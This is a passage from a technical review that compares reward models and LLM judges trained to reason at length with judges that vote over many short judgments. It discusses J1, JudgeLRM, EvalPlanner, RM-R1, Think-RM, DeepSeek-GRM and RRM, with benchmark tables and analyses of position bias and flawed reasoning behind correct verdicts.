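GRPO can only make a judgment more probable if the model already writes judgments like it occasionally. If the model never writes two thousand tokens of checking, GRPO can't reward it for doing so. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests how far reinforcement learning can take ordinary Llama models without long traces to copy.

Its training data are 22,000 synthetic pairs, 17,000 built from real chat requests and 5,000 from maths problems. For each chat request, a language model writes an altered version and answers it. A request for a vegetarian lasagne might become one for a vegetable soup. The answer to the altered request serves as the worse response to the original, so the label is known without anyone judging the pair. For maths, a solution with the wrong final answer is the worse response.

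Whitehouse and colleagues were especially concerned with position bias. They put both orders of each pair into the same training batch, and in one version a judgment earns a reward only if the model judges both orders correctly. A judge that always picks the first response is right in exactly one of the two orders. It would earn half the possible reward under the ordinary rule and nothing under this one. The main J1 models use the ordinary rule on both orders, and the stricter reward is a variant. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model on PPE's correctness part:

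| Training | Right in the first order | Right in both orders | Verdict depends on order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random order per pair | 58.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Both orders, ordinary reward | 59.2% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Both orders, stricter reward | 58.4% | 43.9% | 28.7% |

Showing both orders hardly helped by itself on this benchmark. The stricter reward made the judge more consistent and barely reduced its ordinary accuracy, but more than a quarter of its verdicts still changed with the order.

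A pointwise judge avoids the problem because it scores one response at a time. Training one would normally require a correct score for each response, which people find hard to give. Whitehouse and colleagues split each pair of responses, have the model score each one separately from 0 to 10, and reward both judgments if the better response gets the higher score. As in the Bradley-Terry model, only the difference between the scores matters.

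The 8-billion-parameter pointwise judge was about as accurate as the main pairwise judge. It ranked 53.8% of the same pairs correctly and tied on 9.4%, so it would be right about 58.5% of the time if a coin flip settled its ties. The pairwise judge averaged 58.8% over the two orders. Its score drops to 39.1% if it must be right in both orders, while the pointwise judge has no such drop because its rankings don't depend on order.

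J1's judgments stayed fairly short. Most pairwise versions settled at around 500 tokens during training, and the pointwise version settled at 300 to 400 because it judges only one response. When Whitehouse and colleagues added a bonus for varied output, the judgments became longer but more repetitive, and all six reported benchmark accuracies fell, for example from 85.7% to 84.1% on RewardBench.

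Yet J1 scored only slightly lower than Think-RM, which starts from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model: 85.7% against 86.4% on RewardBench, and 73.4% against 75.1% on RM-Bench. This suggests that training a judge to reason can bring much of its benefit with only a few hundred tokens of reasoning, although the training data also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

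JudgeLRM, by Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, also relies on reinforcement learning alone, starting from Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. It changes the reward instead. The judge scores both responses from 1 to 10, and the reward has parts for the format, for ranking the responses correctly, for being close to the reference scores, and for a gap at least as wide as the reference gap. If the reference scores are 8 and 5, for instance:

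| Judge's scores | Format | Ranking | Closeness | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 9 and 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 7 and 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 10 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 5 and 8 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Even when all the judgments in a group rank the responses correctly, some can therefore still be better than others, so the model can learn from an item that would teach it nothing under a plain right-or-wrong reward. Removing the closeness and gap parts of the reward lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 75.05 to 70.36 on comparisons with human labels.

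Chen and colleagues also rewarded length directly, with a bonus of 0.2 for reasoning longer than 120 tokens. F1 fell to 71.34, while simple agreement with the labels stayed at 78.28%. A test with a 120-token threshold is weak evidence about reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens, but the result is consistent with J1's results with a bonus for variety. Huang and colleagues also left length out of Think-J's reward because longer thinking did not reliably make the model more accurate.

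### Planning the evaluation first

A judge can also waste tokens on the wrong things, so two of the recipes specify what comes first in a judgment.

*Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces EvalPlanner, which divides each judgment into a plan, its execution and a verdict. The model writes the plan from the request alone, so the plan cannot favour either response. For each training request, the model samples five plans and then eight executions of each plan, four for each order of the two responses. This produces 40 judgments per request, some right and some wrong.

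Saha and colleagues fine-tune the model on correct judgments, then train it with DPO instead of GRPO, using pairs of one correct and one incorrect judgment. DPO uses a fixed set of samples, whereas GRPO draws new ones as the model changes. To partly make up for this, they run DPO twice, the second time with new requests and new samples from the improved model. After two rounds on 22,000 pairs, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 93.9% on RewardBench. One round on the same number of pairs reached 92.5%, barely more than the 92.3% from one round on 5,000.

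In a smaller experiment that used only maths problems, the same Llama model scored 84.0% before training, 86.2% after learning to give verdicts without reasoning, 86.8% after copying right judgments, and 90.5% after DPO. Most of the gain came from the contrast between right and wrong judgments, as Mahan and colleagues had found with shorter judgments. Models also scored higher when they could plan freely (86.8%) than when their plan had to be a list of criteria (83.9%).

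J1 uses EvalPlanner's training pairs, so comparing the two is a fair test of GRPO against DPO. With the 8-billion-parameter model, GRPO did clearly better (59.8% against 54.1% on PPE), and DPO left the judge slightly worse than the untrained model. At 70 billion parameters, the gap on PPE was only 1.7 points, and EvalPlanner was half a point ahead on RewardBench. Think-J was also trained with both methods. In its DPO version, a second model completes each pair by writing a trace for the verdict the judge did not reach. GRPO scored higher than DPO on RewardBench, with 84.1% against 83.2% for Llama-3-8B and 85.3% against 83.3% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

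In RM-R1, the judge first classifies the item as a chat task or a reasoning task. For a chat task, it writes a rubric (a list of weighted criteria) and explains the weights. For a reasoning task, it solves the problem itself before it looks at the responses in detail. This resembles DeepSeek-GRM's use of principles, except that RM-R1 drops the criteria when there is a right answer.

Chen and colleagues first have the model copy about 8,700 judgments from stronger models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which justify the labelled preference. GRPO follows, with +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. They measured the contribution of each part with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on RewardBench:

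| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 85.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 89.5% |
| With rubrics or solutions first | 90.1% |
| With sorting into chat and reasoning | 90.8% |
| With copied judgments before reinforcement learning | 91.4% |

Reinforcement learning accounts for 3.7 points of the 5.6-point gain and copying examples for only 0.6, although the paper concludes that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient. In Think-J's tests with the much smaller Llama-3-8B, copying examples before GRPO added 3.3 points, so a weaker model may need them more.

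Copying also made training steadier. Without copying, the judgments of a 14-billion-parameter model grew longer throughout training, and the reward dropped sharply near the end. With it, the judgments first became shorter, as Think-RM's did, then gradually lengthened while the reward kept rising, so length alone doesn't show whether training is improving the model.

Chen and colleagues also trained one of DeepSeek's fine-tuned Qwen models under limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens and tested each version under the limit used in its training. Accuracy rose with the limit, so more room to reason still helps even when a judge can adapt to a tighter limit through training, at least for a model that already produced long outputs.

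### What these recipes share with training for votes

DeepSeek-GRM, which Liu and colleagues built to gain from voting, went through almost the same procedure as Think-RM and RM-R1:

| Judge | Starting model | First judgments to copy | Main training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | Gemma-2-27B | DeepSeek-V2.5 | GRPO |
| Think-RM | Llama 3.1-8B | QwQ-32B | GRPO |
| RM-R1 | Qwen2.5, 7B to 32B | o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GRPO |
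| Think-J | Llama-3-8B; Qwen2.5, 7B and 32B | DeepSeek-R1 | GRPO or DPO |
| EvalPlanner | Llama, 70B | Its own right judgments | DPO, twice |
| RRM | Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | None | GRPO |
| J1 | Llama, 8B and 70B | None | GRPO |
| JudgeLRM | Qwen2.5, 3B and 7B | None | GRPO |

All of these methods need a label for each item, several sampled judgments of it, and a reward or sorting rule that depends on whether the verdict is right. GRPO uses the group of samples to score each judgment relative to the others, not to take a vote. Suppose two of eight judgments are right. A majority vote would return the wrong verdict, but GRPO gives the two right judgments an advantage of +1.73 each and the six wrong ones −0.58 each, which makes the right judgments more probable. Training can therefore correct a systematic error that voting would only repeat, provided that some of the samples reach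 the right verdict and the correction carries over to new items.

The traces from DeepSeek-V2.5, which is not a reasoning model, consist of principles and critiques, while those from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 contain long stretches of doubt and rechecking. Developers also mean to use the verdicts differently. DeepSeek-GRM's scores are meant to be summed, so it helps if separate judgments apply different criteria, whereas a long judgment is meant to stand alone, so the model has to compare criteria within it.

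The reward does not reflect either purpose, and a developer can also take votes from a judge that reasons at length. The RRM and J1 studies both report gains from this combination.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Bad reasoning can earn the same reward as good reasoning, as one of RM-R1's showcase examples illustrates. The trained judge compares two lists of symptoms of sickle-cell disease, gives accuracy the highest weight, and marks one list down for including supposedly atypical symptoms such as vision loss. Its verdict matches the label, but the objection is doubtful because the disease can damage the retina.

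In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges' critiques with human ones on HelpSteer3 to measure how often a right verdict came with a flawed critique. This happened in 44% of right verdicts for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On maths problems, right answers with invalid reasoning were very rare, because a correct number is hard to reach by accident.

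Simple arithmetic gives rates of this size. Suppose a judge finds the real reason for a fraction f of the items and guesses on the rest, getting half of them right. It is right on f + (1 − f)/2 of the items, and (1 − f)/(1 + f) of its right verdicts are lucky guesses. If f is 0.4, the judge is right 70% of the time, and 43% of its right verdicts are lucky guesses. If f is 0.6, it is right 80% of the time, and 25% of its right verdicts are lucky guesses.

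When a judgment reaches the right verdict by luck, GRPO training makes every token in it more probable, and a long judgment has thousands of tokens. Voting offers some protection against lucky guesses when the model is used. If a judge sometimes finds the real reason and otherwise guesses on the same item, the guesses split about evenly and the sound judgments decide the result. A single long judgment lacks this protection, and its length can make a guess look well founded.

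In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) broke human explanations into separate points and counted how many of them a judge also found. In one item, two sets of advertisements had to stay within 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini chose the same set, but o3 counted the characters and found three of the four human points, while o3-mini found none. o3-mini praised the better set for its emojis and for a heading that claimed the limit was met. Across the test, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini matched the human points about half as often as o3.

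They then trained judges with a reward that multiplies two terms. One is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The other is the average precision of the judge's list of reasons:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k} P_k \, m_k$$

H is the number of human points, m_k is 1 if the judge's k-th reason matches one of them and 0 if not, and P_k is the share of matches among the first k reasons. If there are four human points and the judge matches two of them with its first and third reasons, the term is 0.42. If its fourth and fifth reasons match instead, the term is 0.16. The judge gets a higher reward for putting the important reasons first. It gets no reward for a right verdict if none of its reasons match.

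Training on verdicts alone had lowered agreement with human reasons. The combined reward reversed that decline, raising agreement from 25% to 37%, and also improved the verdicts, by 3 points on RM-Bench and 7 on JudgeBench. Agreement with people is still an imperfect measure of soundness, because a valid objection is not counted if the human annotator did not write it down.

The main obstacle is that human explanations are expensive to collect, and most preference datasets lack them. Without a human critique for comparison, a language model is worse at telling whether a critique is sound. On 49 annotated critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time when it judged them unaided and 92% when it compared their main points with a human critique. Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore train a meta reward model on the items that have human critiques and use it to predict the reward for the others.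 They keep updating it during training, because the judge's critiques change and a fixed model would become less accurate. This model grades judgments during training, so it can improve even a single judgment, whereas DeepSeek-GRM's meta reward model filters finished judgments before a vote.

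## What happened when the two were compared directly?

In a fair comparison, two judges start from the same model, learn from the same labels and use about the same number of tokens, but one produces a single long judgment and the other takes a vote over many short ones. Hong and colleagues came closest to this with Think-RM. One long judgment beat sixteen votes by about seven points on RM-Bench, but it won by much less on some other tests and lost on a few.

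### One long judgment against sixteen short ones

All the judges started from Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct and learned from the same HelpSteer2-Preference items. Besides Think-RM, Hong and colleagues trained two judges that write short judgments. One learned to imitate explanations written by people, and its judgments average about 100 tokens. The other learned to imitate explanations by QwQ-32B, the model that also supplied Think-RM's traces. QwQ-32B thinks at length before writing a short explanation, and the second judge learned only from the explanation. It writes about 400 tokens per judgment.

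Each short judge gave sixteen judgments per item, and the majority verdict counted. These are the results for binary verdicts:

| Benchmark | Human explanations, 1 judgment | Human explanations, 16 votes | QwQ explanations, 1 judgment | QwQ explanations, 16 votes | Think-RM, 1 judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 67.8% | 68.1% | 67.5% | 68.6% | 75.1% |
| RewardBench | 80.8% | 81.8% | 78.3% | 79.3% | 86.4% |
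| HelpSteer3-Preference | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.0% | 72.2% | 73.3% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 81.0% | 80.1% | 76.1% | 77.6% | 81.5% |

On RM-Bench, sixteen votes from the judge trained on human explanations took about 1,535 tokens in total, and one Think-RM judgment took 1,799. Think-RM was 7.0 points more accurate with this similar number of tokens. Sixteen votes from the judge trained on QwQ-32B's explanations took about 6,341 tokens, more than three times as many as Think-RM, and were still 6.5 points less accurate.

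Voting changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +1.4 points. If a judge had a 67.8% chance of being right on every RM-Bench item, a majority vote of sixteen independent judgments would be right about 93% of the time. The actual gain was 0.3 points, which means most of the judge's errors were systematic and more votes of the same kind would not have helped much. Think-RM got some of the items that the judge consistently missed right.

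Think-RM's lead on RM-Bench comes mainly from maths, where it scored 72.3% and the better of the two voted judges scored 60.4%. It also led by 6.3 points on chat, 2.7 on safety and only 1.1 on code, where every judge scored close to chance. The overall score weights each item equally, and about 40% of the items are maths. If the four domains were weighted equally, the lead over either voted judge would be just under six points.

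### Where the lead shrinks or reverses

On HelpSteer3-Preference, Think-RM's 1.1-point lead comes to about 21 of 1,920 pairs, which could easily be chance. It was ahead on code but behind both voted judges on multilingual items, and on STEM items it was 2.7 points behind the voted judge trained on human explanations. On HelpSteer2-Preference, a single 98-token judgment from that judge came within 0.6 points of Think-RM, a difference of two pairs out of 352.

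Even on RewardBench, Think-RM beat voting in only two sections. Voting over QwQ-style judgments scored higher on ordinary chat (95.3% to 94.4%), and voting over human-style judgments scored higher on safety (87.4% to 86.4%).

The graded versions produced a closer contest:

| Benchmark | Human explanations, 16 votes | QwQ explanations, 16 votes | Think-RM, 1 judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 68.8% | 69.4% | 72.4% |
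| RewardBench | 80.4% | 80.4% | 84.5% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 71.2% | 72.0% | 71.4% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 78.8% | 75.4% | 76.7% |

In this comparison, voting scores higher than Think-RM on both HelpSteer sets, and Think-RM's lead on RM-Bench falls to 3.0 points. Hong and colleagues took the most common verdict, which doesn't account for how strong each preference is. Voting might have done better still if they had added up the grades, which is easy to do on a scale from −3 to 3.

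The abstract of an earlier version of the paper reports that Think-RM beat both a Bradley-Terry reward model and voting by 8% on RM-Bench. The tables show a lead of 6.8 points over the Bradley-Terry model and 6.5 to 7.0 over voting. The relative lead is about 10%, which doesn't match the abstract either. The closest figure is the 7.7-point gap between Think-RM before reinforcement learning and a single QwQ-style judgment, without voting.

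The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version drops this figure and instead reports gains of more than 10% on RewardBench's hard chat section, more than 5% on its reasoning section, and 12% on RM-Bench's maths. These numbers fit the tables better, where the margins over the stronger voted judge are 12.3, 5.9 and 11.8 points. But long reasoning helped most in these three categories, so the gains are not typical.

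### What differed besides length

Reinforcement learning, which only Think-RM went through, doesn't explain its lead on RM-Bench. The model already scored 75.2% after copying QwQ-32B's traces, before any reinforcement learning. At that stage it wrote 3,229 tokens per judgment, about twice as many as sixteen human-style votes, so that comparison is no longer at an equal budget. But it beat sixteen QwQ-style votes using half as many tokens.

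On both HelpSteer sets, by contrast, Think-RM scored below both voted judges before reinforcement learning. Its lead came entirely from that training, and the short judges might have gained as much from it.

Whitehouse and colleagues report a comparison in which the short judge had the better training. They tested their 8-billion-parameter J1 model, which writes fairly short judgments, beside a Llama model of the same size that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on long reasoning traces from R1. That model reasons at length but had no special training as a judge:

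| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 69.5% | 54.0% | 54.7% |
| Llama-8B trained on R1's traces | 73.7% | 69.3% | 58.4% |
| J1, 1 judgment | 85.7% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
| J1, 32 votes | | | 61.9% |

Here the shorter judgments scored higher on all three benchmarks, and voting widened their lead on PPE. Long reasoning still raised the RM-Bench score by 15.3 points. But a model that has learned to reason at length for other purposes is not necessarily a good judge, and training a model to judge can make up for shorter judgments.

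The scores in this table are not directly comparable with Hong and colleagues'. Both papers tested the untrained Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct on RM-Bench, but one reported 54.0% and the other 63.8%. Different domain weightings explain at most part of that gap, because weighting the domains equally in Hong and colleagues' figures still gives 60.0%. A difference of a point or two between J1 and Think-RM therefore means very little.

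The judges also learned from different kinds of text. QwQ-32B wrote its short explanations after thinking at length, and it could draw on that thinking. A judge trained only on the explanations learns to state findings without doing the work behind them. It may write that a solution makes an error in step seven without checking that step, because good explanations contain sentences like that. Human explanations have a similar problem, since people rarely write down all their checking. Part of Think-RM's lead may therefore come from better examples of how to reach a verdict, and a judge trained on short but complete working might do better than either of these two.

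Hong and colleagues' experiment with the longest and shortest traces is better evidence that length itself helps, because all the traces were of the same kind. However, the experiment did not involve voting.

Hong and colleagues' tables show that one long judgment from Think-RM can beat sixteen short ones. They did not take votes over Think-RM's judgments, so the tables don't show how much a few more long judgments would add.

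They also ran the comparison on a single small model. A second release, *Binary-Think-RM-3B*, applies the same two training stages to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which is from another model family but is not larger. Larger judges may gain less from reasoning. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compared judges with and without reasoning in matched pairs and measured how much accuracy a system could gain by always using the better of the two. That potential gain shrinks as models grow, because larger models already judge well without reasoning.

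Think-RM's judgments are also not very long by current standards. Yang and colleagues conclude from their review of research on problem solving that a single chain of reasoning does worse beyond some length than parallel sampling at the same budget. The small models that Ghosal and colleagues tested lost accuracy at around 16,000 tokens, roughly nine times the length of a Think-RM judgment on RM-Bench. Hong and colleagues' result is consistent with these findings because it covers only lengths at which more reasoning usually still helps.

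### One model with its thinking on and off

A simpler way to rule out differences in training is to use one model in two modes. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can give a verdict directly or think first. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three sizes on RewardBench and showed every pair in both orders. They compared a single judgment with thinking against a combination of several judgments without it, which took three times the computation of one. The last column gives the cost of thinking on the same scale:

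| Model | Section | No thinking, single | No thinking, combined (3×) | Thinking, single | Cost of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Hard chat | 60.1% | 61.7% | 78.8% | 1.9× |
| 4B | Safety | 84.2% | 84.5% | 87.7% | 1.5× |
| 4B | Reasoning | 77.1% | 77.8% | 96.1% | 2.5× |
| 1.7B | Hard chat | 46.6% | 45.6% | 60.1% | 1.6× |
| 1.7B | Safety | 71.6% | 72.5% | 71.7% | 1.3× |
| 1.7B | Reasoning | 65.8% | 65.7% | 86.9% | 2.9× |
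| 0.6B | Hard chat | 44.5% | 46.1% | 46.6% | 1.7× |
| 0.6B | Safety | 47.8% | 48.4% | 48.1% | 1.4× |
| 0.6B | Reasoning | 51.5% | 52.1% | 70.3% | 4.3× |

For the 4-billion-parameter model, thinking beat voting by 17 points on hard chat and 18 on reasoning, and it used less compute. On ordinary chat, the two methods tied at 96.1%. Thinking did not improve the two smaller models' results on safety, and on reasoning items it used more compute than voting for the smallest model.

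This is the strongest support for Hong and colleagues' conclusion, because the weights are identical in both modes. It has two weaknesses. The vote used only three judgments, although going from one to three changed the scores in the table by no more than 1.6 points, so there is little sign that thirty would have closed the gap. Also, a model that normally thinks first may judge worse when it can't than a model trained to judge briefly.

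The compute figures count arithmetic operations, and a figure of exactly three for the combined judgments implies that the model processed the prompt and both responses three times. A system can process them once and reuse the result for every vote, so voting would take less compute than the table suggests. The figures also leave out how long a user has to wait for a long judgment.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compares Kev-4B, which outputs a decision without writing any reasoning, with Qwen3.5-4B, a generative model of the same size. With thinking on, Qwen3.5-4B scored 84.0% on JudgeBench, matching the much larger GPT-5.6 run without reasoning. The study concludes that Kev-4B's weakness on hard questions of correctness comes mainly from its lack of reasoning, not its size. But on a laptop, Qwen3.5-4B with thinking on took a median of 117 seconds per judgment, compared with 0.7 seconds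 for Kev-4B. The study does not test whether voting could have recovered some of the accuracy in less time.

The gap between the two methods is smaller in *IF-RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well judges rank responses by how closely they follow instructions. It uses two larger models, Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.6, and measures Kendall's correlation with the correct ranking, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The judges either check each constraint in the instructions or assess the response as a whole:

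| Judge | Task | No thinking | Thinking | Thinking, 3 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Single constraints | 0.253 | 0.285 | 0.298 |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole response | 0.106 | 0.129 | 0.147 |
| GLM-4.6 | Single constraints | 0.284 | 0.422 | 0.460 |
| GLM-4.6 | Whole response | 0.253 | 0.270 | 0.297 |

Thinking adds more than voting in three of the four rows, but the margin is wide only for GLM-4.6 on single constraints. The exception is GLM-4.6 assessing whole responses, where three votes add 0.027 and thinking adds 0.017. The votes are taken over judgments that already include thinking, so three votes use three times the compute of one such judgment. The table has no result for voting without thinking, so it doesn't settle which method to choose at a fixed compute budget. It does show that long judgments can still contain random errors that voting can remove.

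### DeepSeek's evidence against long reasoning

Liu and colleagues were more sceptical, inferring that longer reasoning does not significantly improve a general-purpose reward model. They ran the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on 300 items from RewardBench, and it did worse than a 236-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on short judgments without reinforcement learning.

Other papers report quite different scores for R1 on RewardBench. *Reward Reasoning Model* gives 84.9%, and Whitehouse and colleagues give 90.6%. If the second figure is right, one judgment from R1 roughly matches DeepSeek-GRM's best result of 90.4%, which used 32 judgments and the meta reward model, though R1 is about 25 times as large.

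The lower figure may come from the same 300 items rather than an independent measurement, because *Reward Reasoning Model* cites Liu and colleagues' paper for it. R1's score of 97.1% on the chat section also suggests this. That score matches 34 right answers out of 35, and a random sample of 300 would contain about 35 chat items. No whole number of right answers out of the full section's 358 items rounds to 97.1%.

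If so, chance accounts for part of the spread. RewardBench's overall score is the average of its four sections, and in a sample of 300 the hard chat section has only about 46 items, so the standard error of the overall score is about two points. A gap of 5.7 points is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, and the prompt probably matters too. Whitehouse and colleagues asked for a choice between two responses. If Liu and colleagues asked R1 for separate scores from 1 to 10, as they did with their own judges, ties may have lowered its accuracy.

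The scores for each section say more than the average does:

| Section | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-GRM-27B, 1 judgment | RRM-32B, 1 judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.1% | 94.1% | 94.7% |
| Hard chat | 73.7% | 78.3% | 81.1% |
| Safety | 73.3% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Reasoning | 95.6% | 83.8% | 98.3% |

R1 is almost 12 points ahead of DeepSeek-GRM on reasoning and almost 15 behind on safety. If it had matched DeepSeek-GRM on safety, its average would have been 88.6%, above DeepSeek-GRM's 86.0%. Whitehouse and colleagues reported a higher score for R1 but found the same pattern. In their results, R1 excelled at reasoning but did worse than their own judge on hard chat and safety.

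RewardBench's safety items test whether a judge prefers a refusal when a request is harmful and a helpful answer when it only sounds harmful. A judge whose standard for refusing differs from the benchmark's will get many of these items wrong, however long it reasons. RRM-32B, which also reasons at length, scores 90.7% on safety after training on preference labels, so long reasoning doesn't cause the problem. DirectJudge, its control without reasoning, scores 89.5%. Liu and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence against using an off-the-shelf reasoning model as a general judge, but weak evidence against long reasoning in a judge trained for the task.

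### Long and short judges across papers

The PPE benchmark allows a looser comparison between judges from different papers. The scores cover three of its correctness tests:

| Judge | Judgments | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | 32 | 65.5% | 69.4% | 56.0% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B with meta model | 32 | 68.1% | 70.0% | 56.9% | 65.0% |
| J1-Llama-8B | 1 | 65.6% | 70.0% | 53.2% | 62.9% |
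| J1-Llama-8B | 32 | 67.5% | 76.6% | 55.7% | 66.7% |
| RRM-7B | 1 | 66.5% | 88.0% | 57.9% | 70.3% |
| J1-Llama-70B | 32 | 79.9% | 88.1% | 66.5% | 78.2% |
| RRM-32B | 1 | 80.5% | 94.3% | 67.4% | 80.7% |

One long judgment from the 7-billion-parameter RRM beats 32 votes from DeepSeek-GRM, a model almost four times as large, by 6.7 points on the published average of three tests. The RRM's three scores average 70.8%, so its published average is probably an error. Most of the lead comes from MATH, where the gap is 18.6 points. The gaps on the other two tests are 1.0 and 1.9 points, and DeepSeek-GRM moves ahead on MMLU-Pro when the meta model filters its judgments.

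The comparison is uneven because the starting models differ. DeepSeek-GRM starts from Gemma-2-27B, which scores 61.5% on these tests before any training as a judge, so DeepSeek's training and 32 votes together added only 2.1 points. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model given only a prompt scores 68.8%, more than DeepSeek-GRM reaches with the filter.

J1-Llama-8B is closer in size to RRM-7B and benefits more from voting. Taking 32 votes raises its MATH score by 6.6 points, but RRM-7B still scores 11.4 points higher with one long judgment. On MMLU-Pro, J1-Llama-8B with voting is a point ahead. The results are similar for the two larger judges. RRM-32B leads by 6.2 points on MATH and by less than one point on each of the other tests, with fewer than half as many parameters as the other judge.

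RRM-7B's advantage in maths is more likely to come from its long reasoning or its starting model than from its training data. The starting model had learned from R1's long solutions before it was trained to judge. The RRMs used far more comparisons than J1, which could explain some of the difference, but RRM-7B's mix left out the pairs built from questions with known answers, while nearly a quarter of J1's pairs were maths problems. Testing DirectJudge on PPE would help to separate these explanations.

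## Which tasks and which judges benefit from each?

Judges that reasoned at length had an advantage mainly on maths, and a much smaller one on general knowledge and chat. One likely reason is that a judge can work out the answer to a maths problem, while choosing between two chat replies often means weighing several qualities. The results also depend on how strong the judge is and whether its errors are random or systematic.

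### More criteria or more working

Zhang and colleagues, who developed Mix-GRM, trained versions of one 8-billion-parameter judge to write judgments with either breadth or depth. To make a breadth training example, they sampled several evaluations of the same pair of responses, split each into criteria with a verdict on each, merged duplicates and dropped the rarest criteria. For a depth example, a model first solved the task, then used its solution to rewrite the judgment on up to three criteria. The trained breadth judge averages 824 tokens per judgment and the depth judge 702, so length explains little of the difference between them.

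The two styles correspond loosely to voting and reasoning at length, although neither version takes a vote. A breadth judgment collects criteria that might come up in separate samples, while a depth judgment needs its steps in order.

The study sorted items from five benchmarks into preference and correctness. The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning (RL) with GRPO:

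| Training examples | Preference, fine-tuned | Correctness, fine-tuned | Preference, after RL | Correctness, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judgments | 68.2% | 72.2% | 68.9% | 76.4% |
| Breadth | 69.3% | 70.2% | 71.0% | 71.5% |
| Depth | 65.9% | 72.8% | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| Both | 70.0% | 73.5% | 72.6% | 78.7% |

After fine-tuning, each judge improves on one kind of task and gets worse on the other. The breadth judge gains 1.1 points on preference and loses 2.0 on correctness, while the depth judge loses 2.3 on preference and gains 0.6 on correctness. Reinforcement learning closes the gap on preference but not on correctness. The depth judge gains 5.1 points on preference and catches up with the breadth judge, but the breadth judge gains only 1.3 points on correctness and ends up 6.2 behind. A likely reason is that GRPO can only reinforce what a judge already writes, and a judge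 trained to list criteria seldom works out the answer.

The results also differ between preference benchmarks, even though the two judges tie overall. The breadth judge is 3.8 points ahead on RMB and one point ahead on each version of RewardBench, while the depth judge is 5.5 points ahead on RM-Bench. Wrong responses in RM-Bench can differ from right ones by a single false term, as in the Schrödinger's cat example, so checking probably helps on some of its "preference" items too.

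The version trained on both styles learned from breadth examples for preference items and depth examples for correctness items. It used the matching style on 73% of test items after fine-tuning and 95% after reinforcement learning, even though the reward depended only on the verdict. This version was the most accurate, but it beat the depth judge by only 1.6 points on preference and 1.0 on correctness.

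One case shows how solving the task first can mislead a judge. A user asks in Japanese whether Afghanistan is really a puppet of Pakistan. One response is detailed but in English, and the other is in Japanese, which the label favours. The breadth judge makes language its first criterion and picks the Japanese response, while the depth judge works through the question first and picks the English one for its content. If the depth judge always starts this way, most of its samples will probably overlook the language, and taking a vote among them would repeat the error.

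Merging criteria from several evaluations can keep a good point that a majority vote would lose, but it can also keep bad ones. When Zhang and colleagues merged four sampled evaluations, keeping the ten most frequent criteria worked better than keeping all of them, which suggests that criteria appearing in only one sample are more often unhelpful than useful.

### The same judge without its reasoning

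DirectJudge, the control without reasoning in *Reward Reasoning Model*, gives another way to compare tasks. The benefit of reasoning on RewardBench varies a lot by section:

| Section | 7B, direct | 7B, reasoning | 7B, reasoning, 16 votes | 32B, direct | 32B, reasoning | 32B, reasoning, 16 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.0% | 87.7% | 92.1% | 96.1% | 94.7% | 96.1% |
| Hard chat | 69.7% | 70.4% | 71.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% | 81.4% |
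| Safety | 85.5% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 89.5% | 90.7% | 91.6% |
| Reasoning | 79.5% | 90.0% | 93.8% | 90.9% | 98.3% | 98.6% |

Only the reasoning section shows a large gain at both sizes. On hard chat, reasoning slightly raises the smaller judge's score but lowers the larger judge's by 4.0 points. That drop is about 18 of 456 items, so chance may account for some of it. On safety, reasoning slightly raises the larger judge's score but lowers the smaller judge's by 4.8 points.

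The columns with votes help distinguish random errors from systematic ones. On ordinary chat, sixteen votes raise the smaller judge's accuracy by 4.4 points, so many of its errors there were random. On hard chat, they raise the larger judge's accuracy by only 0.3 points and leave it 3.7 points behind DirectJudge, so most of its remaining errors are systematic.

A judge can evidently learn to do well on hard chat without reasoning. The scalar model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 89.9% on that section, higher than either 32-billion-parameter judge. But it did poorly on PPE, so it may have learned patterns that work mainly on RewardBench.

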